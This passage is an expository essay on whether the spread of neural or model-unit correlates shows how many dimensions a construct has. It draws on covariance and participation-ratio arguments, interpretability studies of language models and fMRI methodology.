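# Can the Spread of an Effect Across a Network Reveal How Many Dimensions a Concept Has?

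## The inference and the terms needed to state it

Neuroscientists and researchers who study AI models both investigate things such as face perception, reward or morality by recording activity inside a brain or a model and looking for where it changes as the thing under study changes. That thing is a construct, a theoretical quantity or category that researchers try to measure. Activity that varies with the construct is a correlate, whether or not the activity plays a causal role. The result is a map of correlates, from which researchers sometimes draw conclusions about the construct itself.

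They do this in two ways. If correlates turn up nearly everywhere, they conclude that the construct has many dimensions or is not one thing at all. Young and Dungan (2012), in *Where in the brain is morality?*, for example, wrote that morality is "virtually everywhere in the brain" and "may be many things". If correlates turn up in one small place, they conclude that the construct is one simple thing: a patch of cortex responds more to faces than to other objects, so face perception must be a single, simple ability. (In fairness to Young and Dungan, they also relied on what the regions do in other tasks, so their case does not rest on the size of the map alone.)

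Familiar examples count against both conclusions, even though both seem intuitive. If a thousand thermometers hang in one well-mixed room and the heating comes on, all thousand readings rise. The correlates of room temperature are spread across every instrument, yet a single number describes the whole change. If the same thermometers were in a thousand different towns, each would still respond to temperature, but no single number would reproduce the readings. A weather station measures temperature, humidity, air pressure and wind speed, though it takes up only one spot on a roof.

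Research on intelligence offers a real example like the thermometers in the room. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this tendency in a single score, *g*, which typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in test performance. In *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026) compared *g* with the brain's wiring in 38,824 people. They found that *g* was associated with how well connected a region is in 62 to 72 of 85 brain regions, depending on the measure of connection. These are mostly small differences in anatomy between people, not activity during a task. Still, *g* is one number by definition, and it had correlates in most of the brain. *The network architecture of general intelligence* (2026) likewise reports that *g* engages multiple brain networks,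 and treats this as a finding about how the brain produces intelligence. Researchers have thus concluded from widely spread effects that morality is many things, but that intelligence is one thing produced by many parts.

### Units, directions and probes

A unit is the element whose activity a researcher records. It can be a single neuron. In a brain scan, it is a voxel, a small cube of tissue whose many neurons together give one coarse reading. In an AI model, it is an artificial neuron or, more generally, one of the numbers the model computes on the way to its output.

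An activation vector lists the readings of all the units at one moment. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, note that researchers often think of internal states as vectors like this, whether the entries come from voxels or from a model's hidden units. Each vector is a point in activation space, which has one axis for every unit. For the thermometers, this space has a thousand axes.

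A direction is a line in that space, defined by a fixed weight for each unit. As the room warms, the thermometers' point moves along the direction that weights every thermometer equally. To find how far a state $h$ lies along a direction $w$, we multiply each unit's reading by its weight and add the products: $w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n$.

Language models process text in a sequence of stages called layers. In the usual design, the transformer, the layers share a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from these numbers and adds the result to them. The stream at any layer therefore equals the original input plus everything the layers have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

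A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activity. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with 2,048 numbers in the stream at each layer. Reblitz-Richardson averaged the activity over the words of each sentence to get one list of 2,048 numbers. Training then compared 32 sentences about one kind of moral concern with 32 matched neutral sentences, and searched for 2,048 weights and a constant that would give the moral sentences high totals and the neutral ones low totals. Those weights, rescaled to a standard length, are a direction.

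*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares such probes to thermometers inserted into a network's hidden layers. If sixteen probes in sixteen layers all succeed, a reading can be taken in each layer, but the readings may not all be of the same quantity. Success also does not show that the model uses the information. Baker and colleagues distinguish between a state that carries information, one that holds it in a usable format, and one that the system actually uses. A rat looking for food in a maze may carry detailed information about the texture of the walls that makes no difference to its search.

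The number of units that carry a quantity in the residual stream also depends partly on the choice of coordinates. Some parts of a transformer apply a mathematical function to each unit separately, which gives the individual axes a meaning. In the residual stream, Barez and colleagues explain, no operation singles out the axes, and one could rotate the whole coordinate system without changing the computation. A direction that involves one unit before a 45-degree rotation can involve two afterwards, but the rotation doesn't change the number of independent directions.

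### Dimensionality of what, and spread over what

Dimensionality is the number of independent quantities needed to describe how things differ. Researchers apply the word to at least three things.

The dimensionality of the construct is the number of independent ways its instances can differ in behaviour or meaning. Temperature has one dimension, and colour has three for people with ordinary vision. The dimensionality of the code is the number of independent directions in which the activity varies as the construct varies, and it need not match the construct's. Suppose each of a hundred neurons fires only within its own one-degree band of temperature. As the temperature rises, activity passes from neuron to neuron, and the hundred patterns point in a hundred different directions, even though temperature alone determines which pattern appears.

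The dimensionality of control is the number of directions an intervention needs. The idea comes from work on steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by altering its activity along chosen directions. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) define "steering dimensionality" as the number of dimensions in the smallest subspace that reliably controls a behaviour. Adding activity in that subspace should produce the behaviour, and removing that activity should suppress it. Using more directions should improve control up to that number and do little beyond it.

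One direction can be enough to control a behaviour even if the code behind it has several dimensions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal correspond to clearly different directions, but that steering along any of them has much the same effect. Finding that one direction can switch a behaviour on and off therefore does not establish how many dimensions the code or the construct has.

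"Widespread" is just as loose. It can mean that a correlate is spread over units, as when most of the neurons or voxels in a recording vary with the construct, or that it is spread over regions. Spread over regions is a coarser measure, because a region may count as a hit even if only a small share of its neurons vary with the construct. Buchanan and colleagues' figure of 62 to 72 out of 85 is a count of regions.

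Each layer of a transformer adds to a shared stream, so a quantity that an early layer writes once can remain readable many layers later. Reblitz-Richardson reports from earlier work that probes could read moral content at nearly all layers of OLMo-2. Each layer may process moral content afresh, or the stream may carry forward one early result, and we can't tell which from the spread over layers alone.

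Finally, an effect can be spread over behaviours that change together. When scores on many different tests rise and fall together, psychologists have often inferred one underlying ability, whereas neuroscientists may infer many from correlates in many brain regions. Neither inference is secure. *Bridging Brain and Cognition* describes the mutualism model, in which abilities such as reasoning and vocabulary help each other grow. Over time they come to vary together, even if they were only weakly related at first, and no common cause is required. One number may then summarize the scores well without corresponding to any single thing in the brain.

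### Two senses of "distributed"

Researchers often describe a widespread correlate as "distributed", but that word is ambiguous too. In his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), van Gelder observed that researchers had claimed to find distributed representations in many different places and had characterized them in equally varied ways. In a 1991 analysis, summarized in LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, he distinguished extended representations, which use many units for one item, from superposed representations, which use the same units for many items.

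A piano illustrates the difference between extension and superposition. A chord is extended because it takes several keys, and chords are superposed because many of them reuse the same keys. An instrument that gave every chord its own set of keys would have extension without superposition. A map of where one construct has correlates measures only extension, because it doesn't show what else the same units represent. Research on artificial networks uses "superposition" more narrowly, to mean storing more features than there are units by giving them overlapping directions.

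Studies of emotion show the problem with confusing the two. Lindquist and colleagues pooled brain-imaging studies of anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness. According to *The embodied brain*, every region active for one of these emotions was also active for at least one other, and Lindquist's team took this as evidence against the view that each emotion is a distinct natural kind. But emotions can share regions and still have distinct patterns of activity. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* analysed 148 studies with 2,159 participants and identified from the pattern of activity which of the same five emotions a study had involved, with 66% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing evenly. Each emotion had its own characteristic pattern across many brain systems. This removes the argument from overlap, but it does not prove that emotions are natural kinds,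 since a classifier can also separate categories that people have drawn for convenience.

The inference from "localized" has a related weakness when the evidence comes from brain damage. An injury that impairs one ability and spares another may not show that the lost ability was localized in the damaged tissue. In 1994, Farah damaged parts of artificial networks built on distributed representations and produced selective losses like those of patients. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone replied in 2005 that such networks should not be assumed to be distributed throughout. They trained a network on a logic problem and removed its 16 hidden units one at a time. LibreTexts reports that the more local a unit's role was, the more severe and specific the loss. Farah's networks may therefore have contained local parts, and finding out requires examining their internal structure.

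### When spread would count as evidence

None of this makes the inference hopeless. Neuroscientists already know a close relative of it, reverse inference, in which they conclude from activity in a region that a particular mental process took place. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, argued that such inferences are not deductively valid but can still provide some information. How much they provide depends on probabilities, and the same holds for spread. Let $S$ be the observed spread, and let "many" and "one" stand for the rival hypotheses about dimensionality. Bayes' theorem gives

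$$\frac{P(\text{many}\mid S)}{P(\text{one}\mid S)} = \frac{P(S\mid \text{many})}{P(S\mid \text{one})}\times\frac{P(\text{many})}{P(\text{one})}$$

The first fraction on the right determines how much an observation should change the odds. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of many-dimensional constructs have correlates in more than half of the brain's regions, and that 85% of one-dimensional constructs do too. For someone who starts at even odds, seeing a widespread correlate should raise the probability that the construct is many-dimensional from 50% to about 51%. If only 10% of one-dimensional constructs had such widespread correlates, the same observation would raise it to 90%. The inference from a localized correlate depends on how much more likely such a correlate is for a one-dimensional construct than for a many-dimensional one, and the weather station example shows that complex things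 can fit into small places.

Estimating these probabilities would require a set of constructs whose dimensionality is known by other means, and a record of how far each construct's correlates reach. It would also require specifying which of four kinds of spread and which of three kinds of dimensionality are meant. These combine into twelve versions of the inference, and support for one version does not carry over to the others.

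All thousand thermometers are equally likely to respond in the room and in the towns, so a response from all of them favours neither. Better evidence would be that they all rise and fall in step, which is very likely in the room and very unlikely across the towns. Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, worked out a version of this idea for the brain. Suppose one theory says that two tasks differ only in how strongly they engage a single process, and another says that they draw on different processes. If the two tasks produce qualitatively different patterns of activity, that favours the second theory, however many regions are involved. The researcher has to show that the difference in activity between the tasks varies from region to region, and that the regions respond in the same direction, relative to a baseline, in at least one of the tasks. Comparing two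 maps of "active" voxels is not enough, because a voxel that misses the statistical threshold may still be active. The argument also assumes that a single process uses the same regions in every condition of an experiment.

Henson's own example shows how much still depends on the theories being considered. People who recognize a word from an earlier list sometimes remember the moment they saw it and sometimes just know that they did. Henson's team found one region that was more active for "remember" and another that was more active for "know", which seemed to favour two kinds of memory over a single scale of memory strength. In a follow-up, they asked people how confident they were. The "know" region was most active when confidence was low, whether people called the word old or new, so its activity appeared to reflect people checking a doubtful answer. Two processes were still needed to explain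 the brain data, but memory strength could again be treated as a single quantity.

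## Why spread limits dimensionality but does not reveal it

Thermometers rise and fall together if they are in one room, but not if they are spread across a thousand towns. The covariance matrix is a table of how much each unit varies and how much each pair of units varies together, so it can be used to compare spread and dimensionality exactly.

The comparison concerns the signal, the part of each unit's activity that changes with the construct. A researcher can approximate it by presenting each instance of the construct many times and averaging each unit's responses to that instance. The signal from $N$ units has an $N \times N$ covariance matrix $C$. The entry $C_{ij}$ is the product of unit $i$'s deviation from its own average and unit $j$'s deviation from its own average, averaged over all instances. It is positive if the two units tend to rise and fall together, and negative if one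 tends to rise as the other falls. Each diagonal entry $C_{ii}$ is the variance of unit $i$.

Dimensionality depends on the eigenvalues of $C$, $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$. The instances form a cloud of points in activation space, and $\lambda_1$ is the variance along the direction in which the cloud varies most. Each later eigenvalue is the largest variance along any direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. If all the points lie on a plane, at most two eigenvalues are above zero, however many units there are. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015) illustrates this with three simulated neurons whose spike counts lie mostly on a plane, so two directions account for nearly all the variance even though all three neurons vary.

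### One ratio for both counts

Simply counting the eigenvalues above zero would give a trace of activity the same weight as a huge response. The participation ratio is a softer count. For non-negative numbers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ it is

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{(a_1+a_2+\dots+a_N)^2}{a_1^2+a_2^2+\dots+a_N^2}$$

If five of the numbers are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is 5. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) points out that adding a very small eigenvalue hardly changes the ratio but raises the strict count by one. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial on how brain areas pass signals to each other, describes a channel with ten nominal dimensions but an effective dimensionality close to two, because two of the ten carry most of the information.

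Physicists also use the ratio to measure how localized a wave is in a disordered material, as *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) mentions. The same formula can therefore measure both spread and dimensionality. Spread, $S$, is the participation ratio of the diagonal of $C$, and dimensionality, $D$, is the participation ratio of its eigenvalues:

$$S=\frac{\left(\sum_i C_{ii}\right)^2}{\sum_i C_{ii}^2}\qquad\qquad D=\frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

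If one quantity with a variance of 1 is written equally into 100 units, every unit has a variance of 1 and every pair has a covariance of 1, so $C$ is a 100-by-100 table of ones. The diagonal gives $S = 100^2/100 = 100$. The points all lie on the line where every unit has the same reading, so the variance is 100 along that line and 0 in every perpendicular direction. The eigenvalues are therefore 100 and ninety-nine zeros, and $D = 100^2/100^2 = 1$.

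The result is the same if fifty of the units fall when the other fifty rise. Half of the covariances become $-1$, but the points still lie on one line. Similarly, Henson points out that in brain scans a single process may raise activity in one region and lower it in another, for instance because the two regions are connected.

Now suppose three units carry three independent quantities, one per unit, each with a variance of 1. The covariances are all zero and the diagonal is 1, 1, 1, so $S = 3^2/3 = 3$. When the covariances are zero, the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, so $D$ is also 3.

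| How the signal is arranged | Spread | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|
| One quantity in one unit | 1 | 1 |
| One quantity written equally into 100 units | 100 | 1 |
| Three independent quantities, one in each of three units | 3 | 3 |
| Three independent quantities, each written into its own 33 of 99 units | 99 | 3 |
| 100 independent quantities, one in each of 100 units | 100 | 100 |

There is no row with a small spread and a large dimensionality, because no arrangement of the signal can produce one.

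### The ceiling

The total variance of a cloud of points is the same whichever set of perpendicular directions we measure it along, so the eigenvalues and the diagonal entries have the same sum. $S$ and $D$ therefore have the same numerator and can differ only in their denominators.

The squared eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries of $C$ multiplied by itself. Because $C_{ij}$ and $C_{ji}$ are equal, the $i$-th of those entries is $\sum_j C_{ij}^2$. Adding them all up gives the square of every entry in $C$:

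$$\sum_k \lambda_k^2=\sum_i C_{ii}^2+\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2\;\geq\;\sum_i C_{ii}^2$$

The denominator of $D$ is thus at least as large as that of $S$, so $D \leq S$. $D$ and $S$ are equal only if every covariance between different units is zero. The identities are standard, and *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) uses them to write dimensionality in terms of the entries of $C$.

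*Metastable attractors explain the variable timing of stable behavioral action sequences* (2020) gives a more familiar limit, that dimensionality cannot exceed the number of recorded neurons. Spread can set a much lower limit. If one unit has a variance of 99 and ninety-nine others each have a variance of 1, all hundred carry a correlate, but $S$ is about 4, so $D$ is at most about 4.

Spread sets no matching lower bound on dimensionality. If we hold each unit's variance fixed, $D$ is 1 when all the units are perfectly correlated and $S$ when they are uncorrelated. Mixing these two arrangements in different proportions gives any value in between, so the same variances are compatible with every dimensionality from 1 to $S$.

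Where $D$ falls in that range depends on the correlations between units. If all $N$ units have the same variance, and $\overline{r^2}$ is the average squared correlation between pairs, then

$$D=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,\overline{r^2}}$$

Among 100 units, a correlation of 0.3 between every pair reduces the dimensionality from 100 to about 10. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it to about 4. Henson notes that most brain-imaging analyses run a separate statistical test on each voxel. The resulting map roughly shows the diagonal of $C$ and omits the correlations needed to determine the dimensionality.

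### Rotating the axes

Spread also depends on the choice of axes, whereas dimensionality does not. Rotating the axes of activation space replaces each unit with a weighted mixture of the original units. The cloud of points keeps its shape, so the eigenvalues of $C$ stay the same, but the diagonal of $C$ changes because it now holds the variances of the new units.

In the example with one quantity in 100 units, we can rotate the axes until one of them lies along the line that contains all the points. That axis then has a variance of 100 and the others have none. Spread falls from 100 to 1, while dimensionality stays at 1. More generally, if the axes are the eigenvectors, all the covariances are zero and $S$ equals $D$. Since $S$ is never lower than $D$, dimensionality is the smallest spread that any rotation of the axes can produce.

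Engineers who compress language models use such rotations. Storing a model's activity in only a few bits per number is difficult when a handful of units, the outliers, take far larger values than the rest. *PrefixQuant* (2024) describes multiplying the activity by a Hadamard matrix, whose entries differ only in sign, to redistribute the outliers over all the units. If one unit out of 128 had all the variance beforehand, each would have a 128th of it afterwards, and spread would rise from 1 to 128.

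*QuaRot* (2024) explains that a model's behaviour can stay the same when its activity is rotated, because the opposite rotation can be built into the weights that read the activity. *ARO* (2026) adds that every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream must use the same rotation, from the first layer to the last. Two models could therefore give identical outputs for every input even though a concept occupies one unit of the residual stream in one model and thousands in the other.

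However, real networks do not treat all axes alike. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that independently trained models show similar response patterns along individual axes of the residual stream. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes such preferred axes to Adam, a common training algorithm whose updates depend on the choice of coordinates. According to *Partially canonical axes*, the case for treating single units as natural axes is stronger in the human perceptual cortex than in the residual stream. Spread over neurons may therefore reflect how a brain arranges a code. But the proof holds for any set of axes, natural or not, so even in the brain, spread gives only an upper limit on the number of dimensions.

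### Where the ceiling stops applying

A signal confined to three units has at most three linear dimensions, so the ceiling gives some support to inferring low dimensionality from localization. But the ceiling applies only to the recorded units, so setting one for neurons requires recordings of the neurons. Each blob on a brain map reflects the average activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons over an extended period, as Kriegeskorte and Bandettini (2007) point out. If a voxel contains three groups of neurons, each carrying its own independent quantity, the voxel still gives one number, roughly the sum of the three. Its spread and dimensionality are both 1, while the neurons inside have a dimensionality of about 3. If activity rises in half of the neurons as it falls in the other half, the voxel may not change at all.

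Averaging over time hides structure in the same way. A neuron's spike count over one second is a single number. Counting its spikes in each tenth of that second gives ten numbers, which could vary in up to ten independent ways. The ceiling applies again if we treat each time window as a separate unit, but it is ten times as high.

The participation ratio also weights each direction by its variance. If two independent quantities have variances of 100 and 1, $D$ is only 1.02, even if the brain or model relies on both. Even then, the number of independent directions cannot exceed the number of units that vary at all.

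Finally, the ceiling limits linear dimensions, which need not match the number of quantities that the activity represents. For example, if one unit carries the cosine of the angle an animal is facing and another carries its sine, the activity traces a circle as the angle goes round. Both units have a variance of ½ and their covariance is zero, so $D$ is 2, although the angle alone fixes every point. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, call the number of independent variables the intrinsic dimension, and the number of linear dimensions needed to contain the activity the embedding dimension. They describe recordings from head-direction cells in mice, where activity formed a ring that a single angle could describe, but the ring was bent and twisted, and its embedding dimension was much larger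 than one.

Language models also represent some simple quantities along curves. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text, which it needs to predict where the line will break. They averaged the activity at an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six linear dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Replacing the activity within those six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line. But a single linear probe could read the count almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.985$), so the success of one probe doesn't show that the code has one dimension. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would not keep the counts distinct enough, and a separate dimension for each count, which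 would use too many dimensions.

One linear dimension can also hold more than one quantity. For example, a unit's value of 37 could stand for 3 on one scale and 7 on another. A little noise would ruin this code, but it shows that the limit that spread sets on dimensionality does not apply to every kind of quantity.

The shape of the activity also does not always show which quantities it represents. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which suggests a continuous cycle of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether positions between the days have any meaning. They fitted a ring through the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B and moved the activity around it in equal steps. The model's output changed slowly near each day and rapidly in between. Mentioning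 a time of day shifted the activity by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Gupta et al. concluded that the ring behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous scale. Two linear dimensions can therefore represent two independent quantities, one angle, or a set of seven labels.

### The likelihood ratio

The algebra rules out some combinations of spread and dimensionality but does not show how probable the others are. For that we need the likelihood ratio, the factor by which Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds. A simple model shows what this ratio depends on.

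Suppose we divide the brain into 100 regions and call a correlate widespread if it appears in more than half of them. Suppose also that each component of a construct reaches any given region with probability $p$, independently of the other regions and components. A construct with $k$ components then has a correlate in a given region with probability $1-(1-p)^k$.

If $p$ is 0.6, a construct with one component reaches 60 regions on average and has about a 97% chance of reaching more than 50. A construct with ten components is virtually certain to reach more than 50. The likelihood ratio is about $1/0.97$, or 1.03, so the widespread correlate is almost no evidence for ten components over one. It should raise the probability of the ten-component hypothesis from 50% to only 50.7%.

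If $p$ is 0.1 instead, one component reaches ten regions on average and has practically no chance of reaching more than 50. Ten components together reach about 65 on average and almost always pass the halfway mark, so the same observation is now close to conclusive. The strength of the evidence depends on how far a single component reaches, which a map of correlates does not show. One component that reaches each region with probability 0.6 gives exactly the same distribution of hits as ten components that each reach it with probability 0.088, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is 1 whatever the count. Reward, a comparatively simple quantity, has correlates across much of the brain, which suggests that $p$ can be high.

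Region size also affects $p$. A component that reaches a tenth of all small patches of tissue will reach about 61% of regions that contain nine patches each. Switching to a coarser atlas could therefore make nearly conclusive evidence nearly worthless, with no change in the brain. Poldrack found a similar loss in real data when measuring how strongly activity in Broca's area, a region associated with language, indicates that a task involves language. The area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language and in 199 of 2,353 that did not. This gives a likelihood ratio of 2.3, which raises a probability of 50% to 69%. The ratio was 4.5 for a cube of tissue 4 mm wide, but only 1.7 for one 40 mm wide. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* also notes that some structures respond in many different tasks. These structures will add to the spread of many constructs,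 whatever the dimensionality of those constructs.

### Assumptions that would restore the inference

Spread would be informative under a strong enough assumption about reach. If every component has a correlate in exactly one region, no two components share a region, and the components vary independently, then all the covariances between regions are zero and $S$ equals $D$, so one could find the number of components by counting regions.

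A weaker assumption, that no component reaches more than $m$ regions, would still set a minimum number of components, because a correlate in $U$ regions would require at least $U/m$ of them. But this minimum can be badly wrong. Buchanan and colleagues linked *g*, the single score for general intelligence, to 62 or more regions, so a limit of ten regions per component would imply at least seven components. Anyone who applies the weaker assumption to morality or reward would have to explain why a component of those constructs should reach fewer regions than *g* does.

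Henson's method of comparing patterns of activity assumes only that a process uses the same regions throughout an experiment. Henson lists whether that assumption is reasonable as a question for further research. The method does not require any limit on reach.

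## How the method of measurement decides how widespread an effect looks

Any argument based on the spread of an effect begins with a count of the places in the brain where a construct has correlates. This count depends on the brain, but also on how many people a researcher scans, how strict the statistical test is and what kinds of pattern the analysis can detect. Two researchers can therefore study the same brains, and one can find a localized effect while the other finds a widespread one.

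### From scans to coloured voxels

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag neural activity by a few seconds. *Decoding Representations of Scenes in the Medial Temporal Lobes* describes a standard way of turning these measurements into a map. The researchers first line up the images of each brain to correct for head movement. They then warp the images to fit a common template, so that a given position corresponds to roughly the same place in every brain, and blur them with a filter about 8 mm wide.

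Next, researchers predict how a voxel's signal would change over time if the voxel responded to a given type of stimulus. Fitting these predictions to the real signal gives an estimate, for each person, of how strongly each voxel responded to each stimulus type. Finally, they test at every voxel whether these estimates differ reliably between stimulus types across people. If the p-value is below a chosen threshold, the voxel gets a colour on the map, and otherwise it stays blank, even if it responded.

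The threshold can also differ between brain regions. In the scenes study, the researchers expected effects in the medial temporal lobes and used a threshold of p < 0.001 there, uncorrected for the number of voxels tested. Elsewhere they used p < 0.05, corrected for the number of tests, which is usually much stricter for a single voxel. This is a sensible way to test a specific hypothesis, but a response strong enough to be detected in the medial temporal lobes could be missed elsewhere.

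### One effect, many maps

Suppose a task raises activity by the same small amount in all 100,000 voxels of a brain. The average rise is 0.3 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much the rise varies between people. A researcher tests each voxel for an increase at p < 0.001, using a one-sided t-test. The share of voxels that pass depends on the number of people:

| People scanned | Voxels that pass | Smallest average rise that can pass (standard deviations) |
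|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 0.80 |
| 50 | 14% | 0.46 |
| 100 | 44% | 0.32 |
| 200 | 86% | 0.22 |
| 500 | more than 99.9% | 0.14 |

With 20 people, about 3,000 voxels pass the threshold. Neighbouring voxels tend to have similar noise, and blurring makes it more similar, so the 3,000 would form patches that look like a few specialized areas. With 500 people, nearly every voxel in the brain passes, even though the brain's response is the same in both cases and one number describes it.

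The 20-person map also exaggerates the size of the effect in each voxel, because a voxel passes only if its average rise in the sample is at least 0.8, more than two and a half times the true value. If another laboratory repeated the study with 20 new people, it would also find about 3,000 voxels, but fewer than 100 would be the same as in the first study.

The spread of an effect limits how many dimensions the signal can have. Voxels left blank on a map still count towards that limit if they vary with the construct but too weakly to pass a statistical test. A map with only three coloured regions therefore does not show that the signal has at most three dimensions.

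Cremers, Wager and Yarkoni (2017), in *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI*, simulated a similar problem for correlations between brain activity and a behavioural trait. They created two imaginary populations of 10,000 people, each with a brain slice of 4,713 voxels. In one population, about 72% of the voxels were weakly correlated with the trait (0.05 to 0.14 in either direction). In the other, 3.8% were strongly correlated (0.61 to 0.8). They then drew samples of 10 to 150 people and coloured the voxels whose correlations were significant at p < 0.01.

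Samples of 30 from the population with weak, widespread effects looked more like the population with strong, localized ones. With 30 people, a correlation has to be at least 0.46 to pass a two-sided test at this threshold, so every voxel that passes seems to have an effect more than three times as large as the largest real one. Even with 150 people, the average sample revealed less than 9% of the voxels truly correlated with the trait. Yet the chance of detecting at least one real effect was 100% at every sample size. Cremers and colleagues also analysed real data from the Human Connectome Project, a large brain-imaging study, and found that these data resembled the weak, widespread scenario much more than the strong, localized one.

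Those were differences between people, which are usually harder to detect than responses to a task. But tasks can also have very widespread correlates. *Whole-brain, gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes with simple tasks* reports a search for any signal that followed the timing of a task, rather than a response with a predetermined shape. The strongest signals were in the expected places, such as the occipital lobe for visual tasks, but nearly all regions changed significantly, including some that the researchers did not expect to be involved. Signals in the white matter, which consists mainly of connecting fibres, also followed the timing of the task.

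Some of this signal may come from changes in blood flow, breathing or alertness that accompany a task, rather than from neurons that help perform it. These regions would still correlate with the task. Cremers and colleagues argue that in a brain as densely connected as ours, hardly any effect is likely to be exactly zero. If they are right, the number of significant voxels approaches the total as researchers collect more data, whether the construct has one dimension or fifty. The likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses then approaches 1, so the count becomes less informative about dimensionality as studies get larger.

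Noble, Curtiss and colleagues (2024), in *The tip of the iceberg*, argue that conventional mapping methods detect only the strongest and simplest part of a signal, even if the signal extends over most of the brain. Later studies then target the detected regions, often with the same methods, which reinforces the picture of a localized brain. Noble and colleagues want researchers to use models that better capture the brain's complexity, though they still expect specialized circuits for some basic processes, such as sensory ones. Their argument is a good reason to distrust blank areas on a map, but a weaker reason to expect many dimensions, because the undetected part of the signal may add no new ones.

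### When brains do not line up

Functional regions vary in their exact location from person to person, so averaging brains in a common template can hide them, as *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* explains. *The Domain-General Multiple Demand Network Is More Active in Early Balanced Bilinguals* warns that a standard group analysis can miss an effect present in every participant, and that recruiting more people does not help.

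Misalignment between people's brains can also make an effect look more widespread than it is. Suppose a response fills 1% of the cortex in each person, but its position varies between people within an area ten times that size. A group average from enough people could then show a weak response across that whole area.

A searchlight analysis can also make an effect look more widespread than it is. Researchers move a small sphere of voxels, called a searchlight, through the brain and test at each position whether the activity inside distinguishes between conditions. As *On the geometric structure of fMRI searchlight-based information maps* explains, they assign the result to the voxel at the centre. If a single voxel carries enough information to pass the test, every searchlight that contains it may pass. With a radius of three voxels, that one voxel could make 123 voxels appear informative.

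### Does a hidden pattern mean a complex code?

Searchlights are one form of multivariate pattern analysis, which analyzes many voxels together. Researchers typically train a classifier on part of the data and test whether it can identify which condition produced the rest. The classifier often succeeds where voxel-by-voxel tests find nothing. Some researchers took its success as a sign of a multidimensional code, because pattern analysis can detect codes that single-voxel tests cannot detect.

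Davis, LaRocque and colleagues (2014), in *What do differences between multi-voxel and univariate analysis mean?*, used simulations to test whether a gap between the two methods' results implies that the activity has more than one dimension. The gap supports this inference only to the extent that it is rare when the activity has a single dimension, a point they make in a passage that Neuroskeptic quotes at length in *fMRI*, a blog post about the study. The simulations showed that the gap can arise even if every voxel codes the same single linear quantity, because the two methods are sensitive to different sources of variability.

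A simple model shows why. Let $\beta_{sv}$ be the amount by which activity in voxel $v$ of person $s$ changes when the quantity rises by one unit:

$$\beta_{sv}=\mu+b_s+u_{sv}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average effect over all people and voxels, $b_s$ is how far person $s$'s whole region departs from that average, and $u_{sv}$ is how far voxel $v$ departs from the rest of that person's region. A voxel-by-voxel group analysis tests whether the effect is consistent across people, so large differences in $b_s$ can hide the effect. Classifiers trained on one person's data are not affected by those differences. If $u_{sv}$ varies enough from voxel to voxel, the pattern of activity changes shape as the quantity rises, and the classifier can detect that change.

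Suppose a region has two voxels, and we measure them in two people. When the quantity rises by one unit, the voxels change by +3 and +1 in the first person, and by −1 and −3 in the second. The region's average effect is +2 in one person and −2 in the other, so the average across both people is zero. But in both people, the first voxel's change is 2 units higher than the second's, and a classifier that compares the voxels can use that difference. Each person's signal still varies along only one line, so its covariance matrix has only one eigenvalue above zero.

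Neuroskeptic notes that voxels differ in how strongly they respond in practically every fMRI experiment. Pattern analysis may therefore succeed for that reason alone. Davis and colleagues showed that researchers need a test aimed at dimensionality itself, not that neural codes have one dimension. Lustig, in lecture slides on the study, suggests specifying the supposed dimensions in advance and checking whether a model with both predicts the data more accurately than a model with one.

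### A face network in four lobes

Different forms of pattern analysis can also give different locations for a signal. In *The Pathways for Intelligible Speech* (2014), a voxel-by-voxel analysis showed the strongest response to intelligible speech near the front of the left temporal lobe, but searchlights and a whole-brain analysis gave more accurate classification further back.

In *Finding Distributed Needles in Neural Haystacks*, Cox and Rogers found a larger disagreement for faces. They first compared methods on a small artificial network, where they knew which units carried the distinction between two categories. Some of these units responded slightly more to one category in every trained network. Others carried the distinction only as a group, and each could respond differently from one trained network to the next. They imagined this second group either packed together in one region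 or scattered over four.

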